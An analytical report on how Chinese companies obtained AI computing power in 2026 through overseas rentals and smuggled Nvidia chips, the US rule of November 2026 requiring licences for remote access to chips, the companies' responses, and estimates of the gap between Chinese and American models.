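Tan reports doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter. On this view, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adjust an advanced model, but training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. This probably understates what the chips can do. If they were as fast as B200s, together they had about the arithmetic speed of 5,200 H100s and could have repeated V3's pre-training in about three weeks. Training a model as large as the best American ones of 2026 would take far more, but ByteDance and Tencent were renting on a larger scale than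 INF Tech.

### How much computing power China rented

No public record shows who uses which rented chips, so every total is an estimate. In an October 2026 report, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies would have access to computing power equal in speed to 4.6 million H100s by the end of the year, including the equivalent of about a million H100s that was rented. Garcia Herrero cites a rented share of 23%, while 정, relaying the Wall Street Journal, gives 24%. About two thirds of the rented computing power came from Southeast Asia.

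The think tank also projected that, if the trend continued, rented computing power would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, or 32% of the companies' total of 8.8 million. Rentals would account for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million added that year, more than two fifths of the growth. That increase in rentals would be about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

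Natixis estimated how much of the data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. Its base case, which uses known owners and tenants, is 32%. Its upper bound, which assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese, is 63%, so the tenants behind nearly a third of the capacity are unknown. In Malaysia and Thailand, the China-linked share is above 45%.

These percentages measure data centre capacity, not AI chips. That capacity also includes ordinary servers for shopping, video and storage, and a building with a Chinese-linked owner can have other tenants. The New York Times count relayed by Faisal gives a similar share, at least 29 of 85 large data centres, or 34%. But it counts every building equally, whatever its size, and includes companies with partial Chinese ownership.

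The true amount of rented computing power could be far from the Institute for Progress's figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers or, apparently, share the figure with the US government, so nobody outside the companies knows it. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, so a small error in the share rented to Chinese customers would change the total a lot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for customer identification because of this uncertainty, even if the government does not intend to block anyone.

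### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggling is a matter of enforcement, because the smuggled H100s and B200s already needed a licence for China and stricter performance limits would not have changed that. According to 정, the United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025. It planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later if Congress approved the money.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but would probably grow. Later estimates are much higher:

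| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress | To the end of 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | – |
| SemiAnalysis | By late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | – |

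The Institute for Progress figure is 22% of its 4.6 million total. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a similar method, with 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives 118,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the result to about 144,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips a typical seller handles.

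Epoch made another estimate from court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing by the end of 2025. It then had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. The true figure would be about 375,000 if that share is 80%, and 3 million if it is 10%. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, and it also reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Its two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates agree with Epoch's but provide limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

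*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be enough power for about 1.2 million H100s, or for Blackwell chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of this gap could be innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category also includes ordinary servers, but they infer that many are AI servers because those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each.

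Such high prices are suspicious, but they do not prove which chips were shipped. A company might declare a whole rack as one unit, and record memory prices made ordinary servers more expensive in 2026. Even if all the money was spent on restricted chips, the public data would not support the full claim of 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, drawing 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier shipments or on data that SemiAnalysis sells to its customers, which outsiders cannot check.

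### The court cases

The largest prosecution began in March 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They say many of the other servers went there too, but the $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought. News organisations identified the servers' manufacturer as Super Micro, which said it was cooperating with the investigation and that the defendants had broken its policies.

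One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Ruei-Tsang Chang remains a fugitive.

Other cases are smaller. In March 2026 prosecutors also charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, 2026). A plea deal in the Hao Global case supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. That is well under 1% of the alleged total in Epoch's database, so most of what researchers know about large-scale smuggling still comes from accusations.

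### Megaspeed

The Super Micro case and the allegations about the cloud company Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of the H100-equivalents in that database. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed rented out computing power, and *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that it sold remote access to Chinese companies, which would generally have been legal at the time. The criminal investigation concerns whether the chips themselves went to China.

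| Claim | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 chips were missing | Megaspeed imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites | A gap in the count, but not where the chips went |
| An executive sent servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers | A federal indictment that quotes text messages | Prosecutors have charged him, but no court has tried the case |
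| Blackwell chips are running in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang | Bloomberg's reporting | Restricted chips reached China, but not that Megaspeed supplied them |

Bloomberg found the gap in 2025. Chips in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit could explain part of it. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).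 Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases.

The strongest public accusation came on 8 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated shipments to China and hid the real buyers. They also say some customers had ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes an alleged attempt to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. That would be more than 8,000 chips if each server held eight. According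 to the Associated Press, the indictment does not name Alice Huang or allege wrongdoing by her. Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025.

The case became a political scandal when Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later after President Trump intervened. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, which China's embassy called a groundless smear. The attorney general said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. In early December, Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to keep looking. The scandal increased pressure to restrict renting, although the affair is not evidence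 about where any chips went.

### What a company gets from a rented or a smuggled chip

According to the Institute for Progress's figures, rented and smuggled chips gave China about the same total computing power in 2026. But renting a large cluster was easier than assembling one from smuggled chips. Tencent's Japanese contract covered 15,000 B200s. In 2024, sellers of smuggled chips told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000. Deliveries had probably grown by 2025. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case would have held about 16,000 chips at the average price implied by Epoch's figures.

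Smuggled chips also typically cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case in Epoch's database, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, or roughly $51,500 each. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about $1.50 per chip per hour before electricity, cooling and staff, so buying might cost a company that always needs the chips about as much as renting. Renting is much cheaper for a single training run. Repeating V3's pre-training on rented H100s would cost about $5.3 million at $2 per chip per hour, while buying 2,048 H100s at the smuggled price would cost about $105 million.

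Support matters most in training, where one faulty chip can stop a whole cluster. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 2,048 would have a fault every two days. A company that rents can leave repairs to the owner, who has a warranty and access to spare parts. Nvidia says it does not support smuggled products, so their users have to keep spares or find someone else to do repairs.

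Unlike a chip rented abroad, a smuggled chip can process data that must stay in China, and nobody abroad can see who is using it or for what. The military and other customers a foreign provider would have to refuse therefore have more use for smuggled chips than for rented ones. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) found procurement records from universities to which the US government restricts sales. Smuggling may thus undermine the controls' military aims more than its share of China's computing power suggests.

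Smuggled chips are also harder for Washington to take away than rented ones. A smuggled server in Shanghai keeps working whatever BIS decides, even if no more arrive, but a company renting chips abroad can lose access to thousands at once when the rules change. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes a Reuters report from 12 November, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were asking foreign data centres to reserve capacity before the United States tightened its rules. BIS released its rule on renting four days later.

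## November 2026: a licence to rent out computing power

BIS released its rental rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. That is a little over a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the effects visible in early December were mostly changed plans and halted deliveries, not lost access to chips already in use.

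### A licence for the chip, not for the service

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not completely overturn it.

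Under a new section of the regulations, § 744.24, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence when a company exports, reexports or transfers a chip with "knowledge" that it will go into such a data centre. The rule applies the same ultimate parent test to the data centre's customers that earlier rules applied to chip buyers.

Suppose Dell ships servers to a cloud company in Norway that plans to rent them to ByteDance. Dell needs the licence, although it has no contract with ByteDance. If the cloud company instead takes on ByteDance as a tenant a year later, the owner or operator of the data centre needs a licence, because US export law treats a new use as a transfer within the country even though no chip crosses a border. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

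In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring, which rents B200s in Norway, now counts as a Chinese tenant.

The rule covers everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 except separately sold HBM. Foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts normally fall outside US export law, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. A data centre therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a local company build the chips into servers.

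BIS will review applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial for chips that Chinese companies want to own abroad. The milder standard makes some sense because an independent owner can cut off a tenant, but with case-by-case review the rule's effect depends heavily on how officials use their discretion.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

The limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. That is equivalent to 759 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts it at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The table shows how much a Chinese tenant can use without a licence, if it is the only one in the data centre.

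| Chip | Number under the limit | Combined 16-bit speed (petaflops) | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 759 | 750 | 2,540 |
| H200 | 759 | 750 | 3,640 |
| B200 | 333 | 750 | 2,660 |
| B300 | 222 | 500 | 1,780 |

The limit allows four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks with B200s, or three with B300s. In ordinary servers, 759 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, so a 100-megawatt data centre could devote only about 1% of its power to them.

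The newest chip, the B300, is the worst choice for a tenant at the limit. Its high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, but it is no faster than a B200 in the 8- and 16-bit formats developers mostly use for training. A tenant that picks B300s therefore gives up a third of its training speed. H200s are the best choice in the table because they match the fastest options in arithmetic and have twice the B300s' total memory bandwidth. As with the H20, memory does not count towards TPP.

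To see what the limit means for training, suppose the chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about what DeepSeek achieved with V3. Twelve million TPP divided by 16 bits is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and 90 days have about 7.8 million seconds:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Pre-training V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 250 billion for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. A company just under the limit could complete about 60% of that work in 90 days and all of it in just under five months. DeepSeek did it in less than two months with 2,048 chips. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model required about ten times as many operations as V3, so training it just under the limit would take almost four years.

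Under the limit, a start-up can still adjust finished models, test new designs and train small models. Given enough time, it could even train another V3, but that model was no longer a leading one by 2026, as it had been in 2024. The rentals reported before the rule were much larger than the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia come to about seven times the limit if they are as fast as B200s, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider come to 45 times.

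### One tenant or all of them

The rule's descriptions of the limit leave unclear whether it applies to each Chinese tenant separately or to all of them together. The rule's summary refers to data centres that supply "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while its account of § 744.24 refers to access for "an entity". Law firms also describe the limit differently. Wiley applies it to the computing power that "an entity" receives, and Morrison Foerster to the power provided to "companies".

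Suppose ten Chinese start-ups, with no common owner, each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre. Each uses about 6.3 million TPP, roughly half the limit, so on the first reading nobody needs a licence. Together they use 63 million, more than five times the limit, so on the second reading the data centre's suppliers need one. A start-up's access to chips would then depend on who else was renting there. Large companies would probably take most of the allowance, since an operator has little reason to give a small customer part of it.

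The New York Times counted 85 large data centres in Southeast Asia. If the limit covers all Chinese tenants together, those data centres could provide them with at most about 65,000 H100s without a licence under § 744.24. If it applies to each tenant, ten companies renting the maximum in every building could use 645,000 in total, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies rented in the region in 2026. No company could train a very large model in any one of these buildings, but the buildings together would be useful for experiments and for serving users.

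A limit per tenant would also be easier to abuse, because a broker could set up several apparently unrelated companies to rent for one customer. BIS would have to rely on data centres to find the common owner. A combined limit avoids that problem, but an operator still has to find out which of its tenants are Chinese. Until BIS settles the matter, a cautious operator will probably count all its Chinese tenants together.

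### When several data centres count as one

A company might also try to rent 700 H100s in each of several places. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites sharing a single training run would probably count as linked, because they would have to exchange results constantly.

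Looser arrangements, such as reinforcement learning split between two groups of chips, are harder to classify. If the two groups are in data centres with different owners, the owners might not know that the tenant is using both for the same model. The supplier needs the licence even though the tenant's software would have linked the two groups.

The definition may also catch ordinary online services. A chatbot company that automatically sends each request to whichever site is least busy is balancing workloads. If it assigned Indonesian users to one site and Brazilian users to another, with no exchange between them, it would have a better argument that the sites were separate, but it would waste some capacity when one site was busy and the other was not. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the way BIS adds up computing power key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

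### The exception for recommendations

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on recommendations and serves users worldwide. Alibaba can use it for its foreign shopping sites. It does little for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which mainly develop language models.

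The exception depends on what a chip is used for, which can change in minutes. If ByteDance used 10,000 H100s abroad for recommendations and devoted a fifth of their working time to training language models, it would have about as much computing power for that training as DeepSeek used for V3. A data centre would need some way to check what its customer was running.

Developers increasingly build recommendation systems with the same methods as language models, so even an honest tenant may have trouble separating the two. For example, a tenant might train one large model that both answers questions and recommends products.

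### The 90 days for existing customers

Data centres that supplied more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November or "face future export restrictions". If the chips stay where they are and the tenant does not change, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that needs a licence. The wording suggests that BIS plans to regulate chips already in place by threatening to withhold the new ones that a data centre business needs every few years.

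Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. If BIS believes that some of those rentals already required a licence, an operator may hesitate to describe its past business in an application.

The deadline is another difficulty, because the operator must have the licence by 17 February, not just have applied for it. Nvidia says reviews for the H200 have taken more than half a year. If the new reviews take as long, an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. The comment period ends on 19 January, which leaves BIS only four weeks to change the rule before the deadline.

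In the meantime, the companies can train models earlier than planned, though they cannot stockpile computing power as they did HBM in 2024. At 40% of peak speed, Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough for 28 pre-training runs like V3's. A company with its data and model design ready in November could therefore finish a substantial model before it lost access.

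### Five countries and the American exemption

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS can add other countries after the commerce secretary consults the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

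Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that this exemption depends on monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one even if all its customers were Malaysian. The exemption does not cover § 744.24, so Microsoft's suppliers would still need a licence if Microsoft rented more computing power than the limit to Chinese companies.

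The rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule has no national caps but puts a far tighter limit on Chinese tenants in any one data centre.

The table shows how the parts combine when the chips are new and ByteDance is the data centre's only Chinese tenant.

| H100s that ByteDance rents | Licence before 19 November 2026? | Licence now? |
|---|---|---|
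| 500 from a Norwegian company in Norway | No | No |
| 5,000 from a Norwegian company in Norway | No | Yes |
| 5,000 in Norway, for recommendations only | No | No |
| 500 from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | Yes, because of the country |
| 500 from an American company in Malaysia | No | No |
| 5,000 from an American company in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| 5,000 from an American company in Virginia | No | No |

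The last row looks odd beside the others because the licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad. Rentals inside the United States do not need a licence, even though BIS describes § 744.24 as covering data centres "wherever located". Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

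Congress could change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill would extend export law to some foreign use of computing power located in the United States. A Chinese company that moved its training to Virginia would therefore risk losing access there too.

### What the companies say

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), he said everyone would have less advanced computing power, no matter when they had started renting abroad, and that training Tencent's next models would probably take longer.

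Alibaba was more cautious, saying that the rule could affect some of its data centre expansion abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. That would be a change of direction for Alibaba, whose capital spending had risen 60% in the July to September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan.

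Both executives were speaking to investors and may have had some reason to prepare them for bad news, but neither had an obvious reason to invent the problem. Still, their statements are forecasts made within three days of the rule's release, and they gave no figures for the computing power they expected to lose.

The reports about start-ups come from insiders. Cornelißen, citing reports based on Reuters and The Information, writes that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The company was then aiming for the end of the year, but the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027 if the company lost all access to computing power abroad.

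The rule is unlikely to be the main reason Z.ai missed its November date. It took effect on 19 November and gave existing services another 90 days, and companies normally finish most of a model's training well before its release. The rule could have had an earlier effect if providers cut off customers in advance, but Cornelißen does not report that. A delay into 2027 would be easier to connect to the rule.

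Moonshot has given a conditional warning that the time between its major releases could at least double. If training speed determines that interval, a doubling would mean that Moonshot does about half its training on foreign chips. But the rule still allows small rentals without a licence and larger rentals with a licence, so Moonshot may not lose access to all of those chips.

Both companies also face the loss of good training material, a problem unrelated to chips. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been shutting Moonshot out, and that it had started training on the output of Google's and Meta's models instead (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If the next Kimi model is late or disappointing, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the rule and how much to the loss of training material.

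### Budgets for 2027

The largest companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report from 2 December. Its sources are unnamed, and the companies had not yet decided the amounts because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

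Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned spending on Nvidia chips. One source said it had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on them in 2027, so half would be about 15 billion. The table shows what that could buy at autumn 2026 prices of about 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 15 billion yuan | 60,000 | 55,000 |
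| Combined 8-bit speed (exaflops) | 60 | 250 |
| Combined memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 240 | 440 |

Tencent would lose about three quarters of the arithmetic speed it could have had for the money, but less than half of the memory bandwidth. The change would therefore hurt training much more than text generation. These figures leave out the cost of servers and power, and Tencent would have had to rent most of the Nvidia chips abroad instead of buying them.

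Tencent may not be able to buy 60,000 Ascends either. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, so Tencent alone would need almost a fifth of a year's output at that rate. Alibaba had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. AsiaOne's sources say Chinese production cannot keep up with demand.

The companies also want to use their own chips or those of firms they support. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, ByteDance on its own designs, and Tencent possibly on Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. But the same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made by TSMC and Samsung, so it increases demand for these chips while reducing the factory capacity available to make them.

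Some of the money may not be spent at all. Three sources expected Chinese cloud providers' total investment in AI to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If so, Chinese chipmakers' gains will be smaller than the losses to Nvidia and the foreign data centres.

### Halted shipments and loans

Changes in deliveries are better evidence of an immediate effect than budgets. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the licence requirement. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

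Nanos and colleagues repeat these reports without giving numbers of servers or naming the operators and banks. If the reports are accurate, suppliers have gone further than the rule requires, because it allows shipments to American companies in those countries without a licence and to other companies with one. Prosecutors recently charged people over servers sent through Southeast Asia, so suppliers may prefer to stop all shipments there until their lawyers have checked each customer. That caution also affects Malaysian and Indonesian companies with no Chinese tenants.

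An operator that sells its chips before February would take computing power away from its Chinese tenants, even if BIS might later have granted a licence. Over a longer period, the loans matter too, because a bank that finances a building depends on years of rent, and a contract with a tenant that may have to leave after 90 days is poor security.

These reports do not show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Associated Press that the rule cuts off a huge portion of their access. He may prove right, but the large existing rentals have until February, and no published figures show how many have ended early.

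At the same time, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China and TSMC suspended orders from Chinese chip designers. Tencent would therefore have had reason to revise its budget even if BIS had never restricted renting.

### The dispute over the rule

Supporters say the rule makes US controls more consistent. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company already needed a licensed seller to buy the same chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomes the rule and says that America's most advanced chips are not for sale to its "foremost enemy". The controls are still not fully consistent, because the same administration had approved hundreds of thousands of H200-class chips for Chinese buyers earlier in the year.

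The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which follows an executive order in calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff must now interpret a text that others drafted, which may make it harder for companies to predict how they will treat questions such as the limit per tenant.

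Treasury and Commerce had already clashed over Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of restricting chip exports to the company too late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left the day the rule came out for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

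That concern about relations with China could affect enforcement. Case-by-case review lets Washington approve more rentals if talks go well and fewer if they go badly, without changing the rule. Beijing also has leverage, including its control of rare earth exports. So Chinese companies cannot tell from the rule alone how much computing power they will be able to rent in a year's time.

The countries that host the data centres have no such leverage but could bear much of the burden. In Malaysia and Thailand, where Natixis linked more than 45% of data centre capacity to China, operators who built for Chinese AI companies now need licences, other tenants or both. BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. To avoid this, a government would have to check who really uses its data centres, which even the operators may not know.

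American cloud companies may also lose Chinese customers, but they can ship chips to the five countries more easily than their local competitors can, so they could attract the other tenants that Malaysian operators need. This may help spread American technology, one of BIS's stated aims, but it also gives host governments a reason to see the rule as trade protection.

Congress may tighten the controls further. Besides the Remote Access Security Act, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, tracking chips after export, and forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

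### Training at home and serving users abroad

Before the rule, many Chinese companies trained models on rented chips abroad and ran them at home. The limit gives them a reason to train at home and run the models abroad, at least for their foreign users. Training needs thousands of chips in one place, while a company can divide inference among many small sites.

For example, a server with eight H200s can hold a model of V3's size and the caches for 200 long conversations. Reading the parameters and caches takes about 23 milliseconds for each token, so in theory each user gets about 44 tokens a second. A data centre just under the limit could run 94 such servers, enough for almost 19,000 conversations at once. Real servers would be slower, but most people spend more time reading than waiting for text, so the site could serve many more than 19,000 users. A company that needed more capacity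 could rent another site with no link to the first.

Training models in China would be difficult because it would rely mostly on Chinese chips, which have done better at inference, and on the Nvidia chips already in China, which the companies also need to serve users there. A company that serves foreign users from China could free some of those chips by moving that work abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba can do this more easily than Moonshot, which relied on foreign chips to develop Kimi K3 and has neither a chip business nor a large stock of its own chips.

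## How far the controls have set Chinese AI back

By November 2026 the United States had restricted China's supply of AI chips for four years. Chinese companies had far less computing power than American ones, yet that summer their best models were still only about half a year behind. Both sides of the debate over the controls cite these facts. The gap in computing power has causes besides the controls, and a small gap in model quality can hide a large shortage of chips.

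### The gap between the best models

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking the best Chinese model and finding out when an American model first reached the same level. To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI combines the results in an index, which assumes roughly that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Every leading model on this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

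The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the same two models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

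Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the gap seemed to shrink again. A blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated it in two ways:

| Measure | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, from 2023 | Best at the time | 7 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
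| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows both describe Kimi K3 in the same month. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gave 58% of its index to short coding problems and agentic tasks, which Kimi K3 is good at. The model did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

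These figures are backward-looking. The time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model can be longer if the leader is speeding up. Extrapolating from past trends, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, in March 2027. That 11-month gap is about twice the backward-looking one.

Press reports often give the gap between the top US and Chinese models as a percentage of a test score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% for June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with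 US*, 2026).

A small percentage can mean that the models are equally good or that the test is too easy to tell them apart. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the difference:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
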